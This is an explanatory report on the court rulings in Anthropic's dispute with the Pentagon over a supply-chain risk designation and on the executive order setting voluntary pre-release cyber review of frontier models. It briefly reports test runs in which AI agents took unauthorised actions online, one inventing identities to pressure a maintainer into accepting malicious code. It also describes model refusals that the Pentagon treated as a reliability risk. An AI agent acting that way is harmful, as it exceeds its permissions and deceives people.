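Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending her final decision, on 26 March. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, left the designation under the 2018 law in force while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict.

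### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin decided the California case by summary judgment, meaning the facts were clear enough to rule without a trial. She started from the premise that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

Lin held that, under the 2010 statute, Anthropic was not an "adversary" and a risk of sabotage means a risk of covert acts. Congress had been worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, which are different from a company openly arguing over a contract. She thought that treating stubborn suppliers as potential saboteurs would leave the Secretary's power with no real limit. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model, which left only its distrust of the company.

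Hegseth also skipped steps. He told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contains no discussion of any. Ending the contract in the ordinary way was an obvious alternative, given that Anthropic had offered to help. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on one by Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time. Michael wrote it one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result.

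The free-speech claim depended on the government's motive. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech. It argued that a silent refusal would have created the same risk, and that officials had tolerated Amodei's advocacy for years until he refused the clause.

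Lin rejected this. The restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and no one mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and ideology. She also thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have sent new contract language the day after the designation, or discussed working with the company on its Mythos model a few weeks later.

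Lin stressed that the punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement, but that day was also a deadline Hegseth had set before the statement, so the timing fits either explanation. Michael's memorandum, which he wrote to justify the designation, is harder for the government to explain away because it lists the company's behaviour in the press as something that had made the risk worse.

Lin held that due process requires the government to give an American company notice and a chance to reply before labeling it a security risk and taking away its right to compete for contracts. An emergency can excuse delay, but the government had not shown one. A reply might well have helped, since Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models.

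Lin did not rule for the company on every claim. She rejected its separate claim that Trump had no constitutional power to issue his order, and on another she ruled for five agencies because they had taken only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the government on the 2018 statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

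Katsas first noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as making chemical or biological weapons, and to follow a set of written principles it calls a constitution. These restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

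Katsas's argument is strongest where it links the contract to the model's training. If a customer ignores a ban on some use of ordinary equipment, the supplier can only complain or sue, but a model developer can train the next version to refuse. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract this way, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage".

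The statute covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic said in its later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the supplier need not intend any harm, and a model trained to refuse an order presents the risk even if its maker has been completely open about it.

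That reading of the word is possible but broad. A company whose mapping software stops working when the licence expires has also arranged a product so as to deny its use. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. Those findings would be almost the only protection for an ordinary supplier, and judges usually defer to the Pentagon on them.

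Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, having called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). She argued that Congress passed the 2018 law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

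Her reading gives more weight to the words around "manipulate". Sabotage and the malicious insertion of functions are hostile acts, and courts often read a general term at the end of a list as covering things of the same kind as those listed before it. The majority's reading is stronger on "any person", which is plainly broader than "adversary" in the 2010 law.

### The same incidents, read differently

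The courts disagreed about some of the facts as well as the law. One of the refusals was probably a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude rejected some of the staff's prompts. Lin treated this as a technical problem that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix. Katsas thought refusals of this kind supported the fear that Claude would not do what the government asked.

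The overseas operation is a similar case. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive, in conversation with a software supplier, questioned the use of Claude. Lin noted that the company did nothing to stop it and that, before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection. Katsas emphasised the uncertainty the episode had left.

Testing should narrow this gap. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of Claude before installing it, using prompts like those its staff will send, and Lin found no evidence that the tests were inadequate. But testers cannot try every request, so the Pentagon would still need some confidence in the supplier, and by March it had no confidence in Anthropic.

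### Where the rulings fit together and where they conflict

Both courts can be right, because the two statutes set different tests. The 2010 law requires an adversary planning sabotage, which Lin decided Anthropic is not. The 2018 law, as the D.C. Circuit majority reads it, requires only a person who may "manipulate" a product, and the court decided that Anthropic fits that description. The rulings are in some tension over the duty to consider less intrusive measures, which both laws impose. Lin found the Pentagon's procedural failures serious enough to matter. According to Anthropic's petition, the D.C. majority excused the shortfalls in its own case as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

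Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Contractors may use Claude in the rest of their business, and civilian agencies may buy it. Press reports from early September that the designation was overturned are out of date. They describe the designation under the 2010 law and came before the ruling on the other one.

The constitutional holdings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Hegseth and Trump had punished Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded it for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting regulation of AI. The holdings conflict partly because Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, and a narrow exclusion can be lawful when a boycott is not. But this doesn't fully explain the conflict, because she held that the designation of 3 March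 was itself retaliation, and the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld has the same date and followed the same dispute.

The two rulings conflict most directly on due process. Lin required a hearing before the designation, while the D.C. Circuit accepted prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards. Lin relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's own decision of 18 August in favour of Hesai, a company the government had put on a list of "Chinese military companies". The judges in that case required notice and a chance to reply before the listing. It would be strange if a firm accused of links with the Chinese military were entitled to more warning than an American contractor, although the 2018 law expressly allows delay in urgent cases.

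Neither court has to follow the other. San Francisco is in the Ninth Circuit, which has not yet ruled on the dispute. Only the Supreme Court could settle the constitutional questions for the whole country.

### Who supported each side

Outside groups can file amicus briefs to give a court their views on a case. The D.C. Circuit listed fifteen supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government.

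The company's backers included former service secretaries, retired senior officers and Leon Panetta, a former Secretary of Defense. Employees of OpenAI and Google also wrote in support, in a personal capacity, although their own companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Other supporters included Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and TechNet and three other technology trade associations (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). The only brief for the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

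In the California case, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed jointly with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and others. Thirty-eight people who work on AI told Lin that the government's measures would discourage those who understand the technology best from debating its dangers.

Many of these supporters may not defend Anthropic's two restrictions. A trade association can think that the Pentagon is entitled to "all lawful uses" and still fear that its own members will be penalized next if they refuse a contract clause. The number of briefs shows how widely contractors and lawyers worry about the penalty, but it is much weaker evidence on whether developers should set limits.

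### What remains open

Neither court decided whether Claude is fit for autonomous weapons or whether the surveillance that worried Anthropic would be legal. They also did not give developers a right to keep the Pentagon as a customer on their own terms. If officials had quietly let the contract lapse in February, Anthropic would have had little to sue over.

The rulings also leave developers unsure how to set a limit safely. Suppose a company bans some use in its contract, but promises never to train its models to enforce the ban and lets the Pentagon check each version. The promise should help, because Katsas's argument depends on a company being "willing and able" to use training. But it may not help enough, because any developer can still change its next model, and the Pentagon told Lin that it feared secret changes whatever its contract said.

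On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same panel or the full court. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) summarised the company's main argument as a warning that American companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth bypassed the notice required by the 2018 law, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due-process decisions, and that the majority ignored evidence of retaliation.

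The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept when two federal courts have just reached opposite conclusions about the same dispute, but full-court rehearings are rare and the judges can refuse one without giving reasons. The parties had evidently not settled by then. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against her final judgment.

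Congress could make much of this irrelevant. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of Lin's July hearing, mentions a pending defence bill that would forbid designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. But if legislators added that ban only to the 2010 law, under which Anthropic has already won, the Pentagon could still use the 2018 law.

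## The case for government review before release

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over what the government may do with a model it has bought. Review before release is about everybody else who might use a model. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Some frontier models give outsiders, such as criminal gangs, capabilities that only states used to have.
2. Much of the harm from misuse falls on people who are not the developer's customers.
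3. Only the state holds the classified knowledge needed to judge some threats.
4. A release is hard to undo.
5. Defenders who get a model early can repair their systems before attackers have it.

If all five premises are true, somebody should test the most capable models before release, the government should be involved, and defenders should get the models before the public does. The premises don't settle whether a developer may refuse.

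### How strong the premises are

Anthropic's Claude Mythos convinced many officials that AI could put a state's capabilities in private hands. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that such models have found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders can fix them. The NSA's behaviour is some evidence for the officials' view. The agency has been testing Mythos on the defences of American military networks and on finding weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A model that interests the NSA is probably useful for work that states do. But the NSA's staff already know how to turn a flaw into an operation, so their interest doesn't show that a beginner could do the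 same.

The premise that AI can harm people who don't use it is the easiest to accept. A hospital that has never bought an AI model can lose its records because a criminal used one. In August UK AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

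That incident happened during testing, though, so a check at release would have come too late. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) had made this objection in May, arguing that tests of public products miss risks arising inside the laboratories.

Classified knowledge gives government reviewers an advantage over companies for only some threats. The NSA may know which flaws a foreign service is already exploiting, and no company can design a test around information it doesn't have. But hospitals and banks mostly run commercial software, which private researchers may know as well as officials do. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre has completed more than 40 evaluations before deployment. Chris Fall, speaking as its director, justified the work by the need for "independent, rigorous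 measurement science", which is an argument for expertise and independence rather than for access to classified information.

How hard a release is to undo depends on the kind of model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take the copies back. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, although this won't reverse break-ins already carried out with it. This reason for review before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, yet the White House told developers in August that its testing programme would leave them out. Nextgov/FCW noted that on the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. Leaving out open-weight models would be reasonable while they were far behind closed models at hacking, but not once they caught up.

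Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos and shared a preview with 150 organisations in cyber defence so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. This head start is limited, since Anthropic estimates that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*. Once a flaw is found, the software's maker still has to write a patch, and then a hospital, for example, has to install it, perhaps on a scanner that doctors need all day. Attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw was, so an organisation that installs patches slowly may be worse off for a while.

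### Voluntary review or a licence

A developer has less reason to look for harm that falls on outsiders, and the developers least interested in looking are the most likely to decline a voluntary test. This is a good argument for making review compulsory. The Congressional Research Service also sees gaps in the voluntary arrangement if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

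*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory vetting of AI models before release. Sexton notes that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. His case relies on what models could do in the wrong hands and on the value of checking first. It seems to rely much less on classified knowledge, since he complains that the civilian testing centre's budget is too small.

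Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove a model safe before release, as makers of new drugs must. Such a requirement makes most sense if a release is nearly irreversible, since otherwise a regulator could wait for problems to appear and then order the model withdrawn. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, treats Hassett's idea as an overreaction but warns that improvised responses will work badly for the next model like Mythos.

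The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring developers to pass a federal review to remain eligible for government contracts, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. The review would cover whether models can help with weapons development and cyberattacks, so the group's argument rests mainly on the premise about dangerous capabilities.

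Supporters of voluntary review argue mainly that it offers a chance to repair systems early. Rob Nichols of the American Bankers Association, quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026), welcomed Trump's order because it should help banks learn about flaws and fix them, if community banks get the information in time. He is also concerned about harm to outsiders, since his members would be among the victims of an attack. Senator Mark Warner shared that concern, but at a hearing the day after Trump signed the order, he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system and national security at risk. Bessent replied that the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety", as FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026)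 reported.

Cairncross wants to avoid regulation because he says rules would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials finished writing them. He prefers a flexible structure in which government and companies exchange information. He is right about rules that specify technical details, but a simple duty to give officials access to a new model would go out of date much more slowly.

Jay Clayton, head of the Super Intelligence Force, addresses the harm to outsiders but puts more weight on what happens after it occurs. He said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). His task force is considering mandatory incident reports, which would help officials learn from a failure, but only after the first victims had been hurt.

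There is more agreement about testing than these proposals suggest. In 2023 leading developers promised the Biden White House to test their systems before public release, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, see Trump's order as a continuation of that approach. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) opposes pre-approval but concedes that the major developers have generally not objected to government access; its concern is what officials do with that access.

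### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, sets out the procedure for voluntary review.

The procedure starts with a classified benchmark, which is a set of scored tests. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. A hacking benchmark might contain fifty programs with hidden flaws and count how many the model can find and turn into working attacks. There are decent reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold, and the tests might reveal flaws that nobody has fixed. But outside experts cannot point out a bad test they have never seen. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards.

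It is also unclear how often models will reach the threshold. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that the framework is meant only for a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for each new version of a model, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The order does not contain those words. If officials keep the threshold fixed while models improve, every new frontier model will eventually exceed it, but if they review only big jumps, a developer could reach the same capability in several small steps without a review.

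The NSA's director then decides whether a particular model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon. The Commerce Department, which houses the civilian testing centre, helps to design the process but is not among those consulted on this decision. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) recounted a Washington Post report from May that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. A developer may ask for a decision during a model's development, but the order sets no deadline for the NSA to answer and gives the developer no way to appeal.

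If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted ...". Access could mean an account on the developer's servers or a copy of the weights, which carry very different risks of theft. The order calls for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirement on use could be especially important, because a developer may want a promise that the NSA won't use test access for its own cyber operations. The details should be in the framework, which CBS News found was still unpublished in September.

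The developer and the government also select the trusted partners together. The order's stated aims for the selection are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it contains no list of partners and no criteria for choosing them. The choice has commercial consequences, because a security company with early access to the best model can offer its clients something its rivals cannot. A developer might favour its biggest customers, while officials might prefer a company whose software runs many of the country's water pumps.

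Finally, section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Testers who are alarmed on the thirtieth day can therefore ask the developer to delay release, but section 3 gives them no power to require a delay. The clause only rules out using section 3 as the authority for a licensing requirement. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and another part of section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have.

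### A timeline for an invented model

Some reports have described the 30 days as a period before publication. Breaking Defense did so, and had the government and the trusted partners sharing the same 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) has the order right: the period runs before the release to trusted partners, which comes earlier. Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron in 2027:

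- 1 February: The developer's own tests show that Heron is much better at finding flaws than its predecessor. The company asks whether the model is covered.
- 22 February: The NSA's director decides that it is.
- 1 March: The government gets access.
- 31 March: Thirty days later, Heron goes to forty trusted partners that the developer and officials have chosen together.
- April and May: The partners use Heron to search their own software and write patches.
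- 1 June: The developer releases Heron to the public.

The government gets the model 92 days before the public, and the partners get it 62 days before the public. If the 30 days ran before public release, both would get it on 2 May, and the partners would lose half their time for repairs.

The order sets only the interval between 1 and 31 March, and that interval is a maximum. It sets no minimum period for repairs, so the developer could release Heron to the public on 1 April, when its partners would have barely started. If a developer has no partner stage, the sensible reading is that the 30 days would run before its first release to anyone outside the company, but the wording is unclear.

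Sacks thinks developers can comply without delaying a release, because they can do their other preparations at the same time. He says the lawyers who draft such orders told him that 30 days means calendar days. Levi and colleagues advise customers to prepare for possible delays. Sacks will be right about a company that already spends a month on final checks, unless those checks produce a new version that officials have to test again.

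### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

Finding thousands of flaws can lead to duplicated work and leave software maintainers with more reports than they can sort. Two AI companies might report the same flaw in one widely used program while nobody checks another. A program's maintainers may be a few volunteers who receive 300 reports in a week, some of them wrong, and cannot tell which matters most.

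Section 2(d) of the order therefore requires an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes three groups of participants: AI companies, or others using their models, search for flaws; software companies write the patches; and operators of critical infrastructure, such as utilities and banks, install them. Engineers from government and industry are supposed to check that a reported flaw is real, remove duplicates and decide what to fix first, according to a senior official cited in Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026).

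The White House (2026) says that Gold Eagle has already begun to receive and rank flaws, but it gives no figures and does not name the companies involved. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places the clearinghouse in the Treasury, while SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) says the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

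Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not require companies to make them. Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate to join. Latham & Watkins points out that the order does not protect submitted information from public-records requests or from use in a later enforcement case. A bank that reports a weakness in its own systems could therefore be giving its regulator evidence against itself.

A central store of unfixed flaws would also be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. The order has no rule on whether the NSA may exploit a flaw that a company has reported but nobody has fixed.

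Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Most organisations cannot fix everything, so a reliable list of the ten most urgent vulnerabilities may help a small utility more than access to the model that found them.

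### Why only cyber capability counts

A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, even if it could help somebody make a pathogen or was excellent at planning air strikes. The Commerce Department's centre could still test such a model under its own voluntary agreements. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* reports that the framework finished in August is also limited to hacking.

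Trump gave no reason for this limit in the order. The most obvious one is that he issued the order in response to Mythos, and the alarm over Mythos was about software flaws. Cyber capability is also easier to test than biological capability. A tester can give a model a copy of a program and see within hours whether its attack works, while an equivalent test in biology may need a laboratory and people with dangerous skills.

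Early access also has a clearer benefit in cyber security than in biology, because software makers can often patch a flaw within weeks. Nobody can immunize a population against a new pathogen in 30 days, so a biological review would have to lead to stronger safeguards or a delayed release. If the developer refused both, officials would need the power to block the release, which section 3 does not give them.

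For direct military use, the Pentagon wants models that plan operations well, and NSPM-11 already covers how it should use them. But releasing an American model can also give a foreign army a better planning tool, and the order provides no review for that risk.

The limit looks narrower now than it did in June. The voluntary accord of 29 September covers biosecurity and chemical threats as well as cyber security, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force is looking at biosecurity too. If the reason for review is that private developers hold dangerous capabilities, there seems to be little reason to exclude biology permanently.

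### Comparison with other dual-use goods

The Congressional Research Service compares the order with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries agree on lists of sensitive items such as sensors, lasers and avionics. The lists are public and give technical limits. A thermal camera maker can check whether a camera model exceeds the limit and, if so, apply for a licence to sell it to a particular buyer abroad.

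Some of this would carry over to AI. Legislators can publish a threshold for models. Laws in California and New York, and a bill that Illinois legislators had passed by June, define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. A licence could also come with conditions, such as stronger security for the weights. Choosing trusted partners already resembles an export official's check on a foreign buyer.

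*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have taken authority over every dual-use technology that changed the balance of state power, at least in national-security applications. Its examples include space launch and telecommunications. That limit matters because authority over what the armed forces buy is much narrower than authority over what a company may sell to the public. Space launch is also easy to license, since rockets are few and nobody can launch one unnoticed.

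Models are harder to control than cameras or rockets, partly because they can be copied. A thief who steals a model's weights can run copies of it on many computers, whereas a thief who steals a rocket has only that rocket.

Second, a developer may change its model every few weeks, while a camera or a drug stays much the same after approval. This difference weakens Hassett and Sexton's comparison with medicines. The order has no rule on whether an update to a covered model starts another 30 days.

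The third is remote access. An export licence normally covers an item that leaves the country, but a hosted model stays on the developer's servers while people elsewhere send it requests. In June the US government told a leading developer to apply for licences before releasing its most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the developer withdrew the models worldwide, partly because the restriction was impractical. To comply, an AI service would have to know the nationality of every user, including each employee of its American customers.

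Remote access also helps regulators. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for attacks, close an account or withdraw a capability overnight, whereas the maker of a laser usually cannot tell what a buyer does with it. A licence for such a service could require monitoring after release, which officials can rarely demand for exported goods.

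## The case for statutory rules and the case against any review

Executive Order 14409 lets officials decide which models need review, who gets them early and how much the public learns. Some critics accept that the government should examine frontier models but want Congress to set the terms. Others think any review, however well designed, will slow American developers and give politicians power over them.

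### Five questions about official discretion

The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, concedes that review before release is reasonable in principle. She objects that the present arrangement depends on relationships between officials and companies instead of rules. As a test, she asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

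- What makes a model covered? Officials should publish the kinds of capability that count and the standard of evidence. A developer could then predict, before training ends, whether a model faces review.
- How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? There should be a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.
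- Who gets early access? About 100 organisations had it by August, and officials had published no criteria.
- What can a developer do about a wrong decision? It should get written reasons, with narrow redactions for security, and an appeal to a different authority.
- What will the public learn, and when? Officials should publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

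De Mooy's precedent for the first answer is export control on encryption. Officials published the key lengths that triggered controls but kept their assessment methods secret. Hacking ability, however, can't be counted the way key length can. Computing power is the usual substitute, but further training can make a model much more capable without taking it over the threshold. De Mooy would therefore use a published threshold only to select models for closer testing. That seems right, although it would subject some harmless models to testing.

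Her answer on time limits would constrain officials most. Suppose testers find on the last day of a review that a model can break into the software that runs most hospital pharmacies. Officials would have to either set a fixed delay or restrict the model under a law they could name, and explain their choice in writing. They could not cite Section 3 of the order as that law.

Two leading developers want Congress to legislate. Anthropic has called for a statutory power to block unsafe deployments, and OpenAI called in September for mandatory national rules. Both have commercial as well as public-spirited reasons. A law that binds every developer would stop rivals from skipping tests to release first, and a company that already tests heavily could comply more cheaply than a newcomer.

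### Licensing without a licence

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the present arrangement as "de facto licensing" that has been voluntary in name only since the June export order against Anthropic. The phrase means that a company may legally release a model but in practice waits for officials to agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation on the political right, had already reached much the same conclusion. A formal licence would at least come with published criteria and a way to challenge a refusal.

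Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that in October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments.

Just Security raises the more extreme possibility that a developer never releases a covered model to the public and shares it only with the government and a few trusted partners. The order does not rule this out. But a developer that has spent a billion dollars on a model will want to sell it widely, so this outcome is likely only if the government pays well or applies pressure.

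Some reforms would not need Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards while cleared agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does.

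These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff. They don't rely on developers for money, but they do depend on the Pentagon, which sponsors several of them. They would probably be good at finding a flawed test but less able to resist a general who wanted a particular result.

Biden's 2024 memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI models by agencies and required extra scrutiny of others. EPIC objects that Trump's replacement has no equivalent, and that it refers to the privacy of "American citizens" when constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. Trump could remove the safeguards with a new memorandum because Biden had created them by memorandum. Repealing a statute would take a vote in Congress, which supports the case for legislation.

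The best argument against waiting for a statute is that Congress is slow. Trump's executive order gave officials 60 days to build a testing process, and they roughly met that deadline. House members published a draft law two days after he signed the order, but six months later they were still rewriting its main safety provisions. Appeals could also be slow. Anthropic waited more than five months for its first final ruling on the supply-chain designations, so an appeal against a 30-day review would need its own deadline. These are good reasons to start with an executive order, but they don't explain why officials can't publish their criteria or justify their decisions now.

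### The case against any review

Opponents of review object first to the delay. A frontier model earns the most while it is ahead of its rivals. For a developer that releases a new model every three months, a 90-day review would last a whole product cycle, and Chinese developers would not have to wait.

Supporters of review can point out that leading American companies already let the Commerce Department's centre test their models and still release new ones often. This shows that companies can tolerate testing, but they negotiated those tests themselves, so a compulsory wait could still be too burdensome.

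Review may also favour large firms. Dealing with a classified process takes lawyers, cleared staff and secure rooms. If that costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion could easily afford it, but one with revenue of $20 million could not. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics approves of the order's voluntary approach but fears that it could become a gatekeeping system that protects incumbents.

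The obvious answer is to exempt small companies. Representative Scott Franklin defends the bill he co-sponsors by saying that it covers only a handful of developers, as quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But a small laboratory can also build something dangerous, and an exemption does nothing for a small security company whose larger competitor has become a trusted partner.

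A duty to get approval would especially burden people who publish their models or methods. American courts are hostile to prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The First Amendment probably protects publishing an algorithm, though perhaps not a model's weights. Courts would also expect Congress to grant such a broad power clearly, so the legal objection is stronger against a licence created by the president than against one created by statute. For now the burden on publication is mostly hypothetical, since the White House has left open-weight models out of its tests.

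Political control is the most serious worry. Stout warns that future administrations could gain too much leverage over developers. An official who disliked a company's views might delay its model or steer early access towards its rivals, and secrecy would make this hard to prove. Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic makes this concern credible.

Supporters of a statute can reasonably answer that the government would keep its contracts and export controls even if Trump scrapped the review, so a company would still have reason to please officials. Published criteria and written reasons would make favouritism easier to detect. Opponents can reply that a licensing law would give officials another power to abuse. That is a fair objection to a licence but a weak one to a duty to publish an audit.

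### The order Trump postponed

People who feared the order would slow the industry nearly stopped it altogether. The White House sent companies a draft late on Tuesday 19 May, and Trump planned to sign it two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony when he called it off. He said of the order that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", and Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) quotes him as worrying that it "could have been a blocker".

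SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Politico report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. This disagreement among large developers complicates the claim that review simply serves them.

Accounts differ on how long before release the draft asked developers to give officials access. SiliconANGLE describes at least 90 days, while Fortune and the lobbying firm BGR (2026) describe up to 90 days, which would let a developer offer much less. The second version is more likely because the signed order also says "up to", with a lower number of days.

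Trump signed the revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. BGR identifies two notable changes from the draft. The maximum fell from 90 days to 30, although some industry officials had wanted 14. The agencies developing the classified benchmark must now consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, whereas the draft named only the director. The White House said on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to Fortune (2026).

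Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry but thought Sacks had "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

The shorter period did not solve every practical problem. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported a concern that a developer might not be able to share a model with allied governments during the 90 days. Britain's testers, for instance, might have had to wait until the Americans finished. Conner was still asking about the issue in October.

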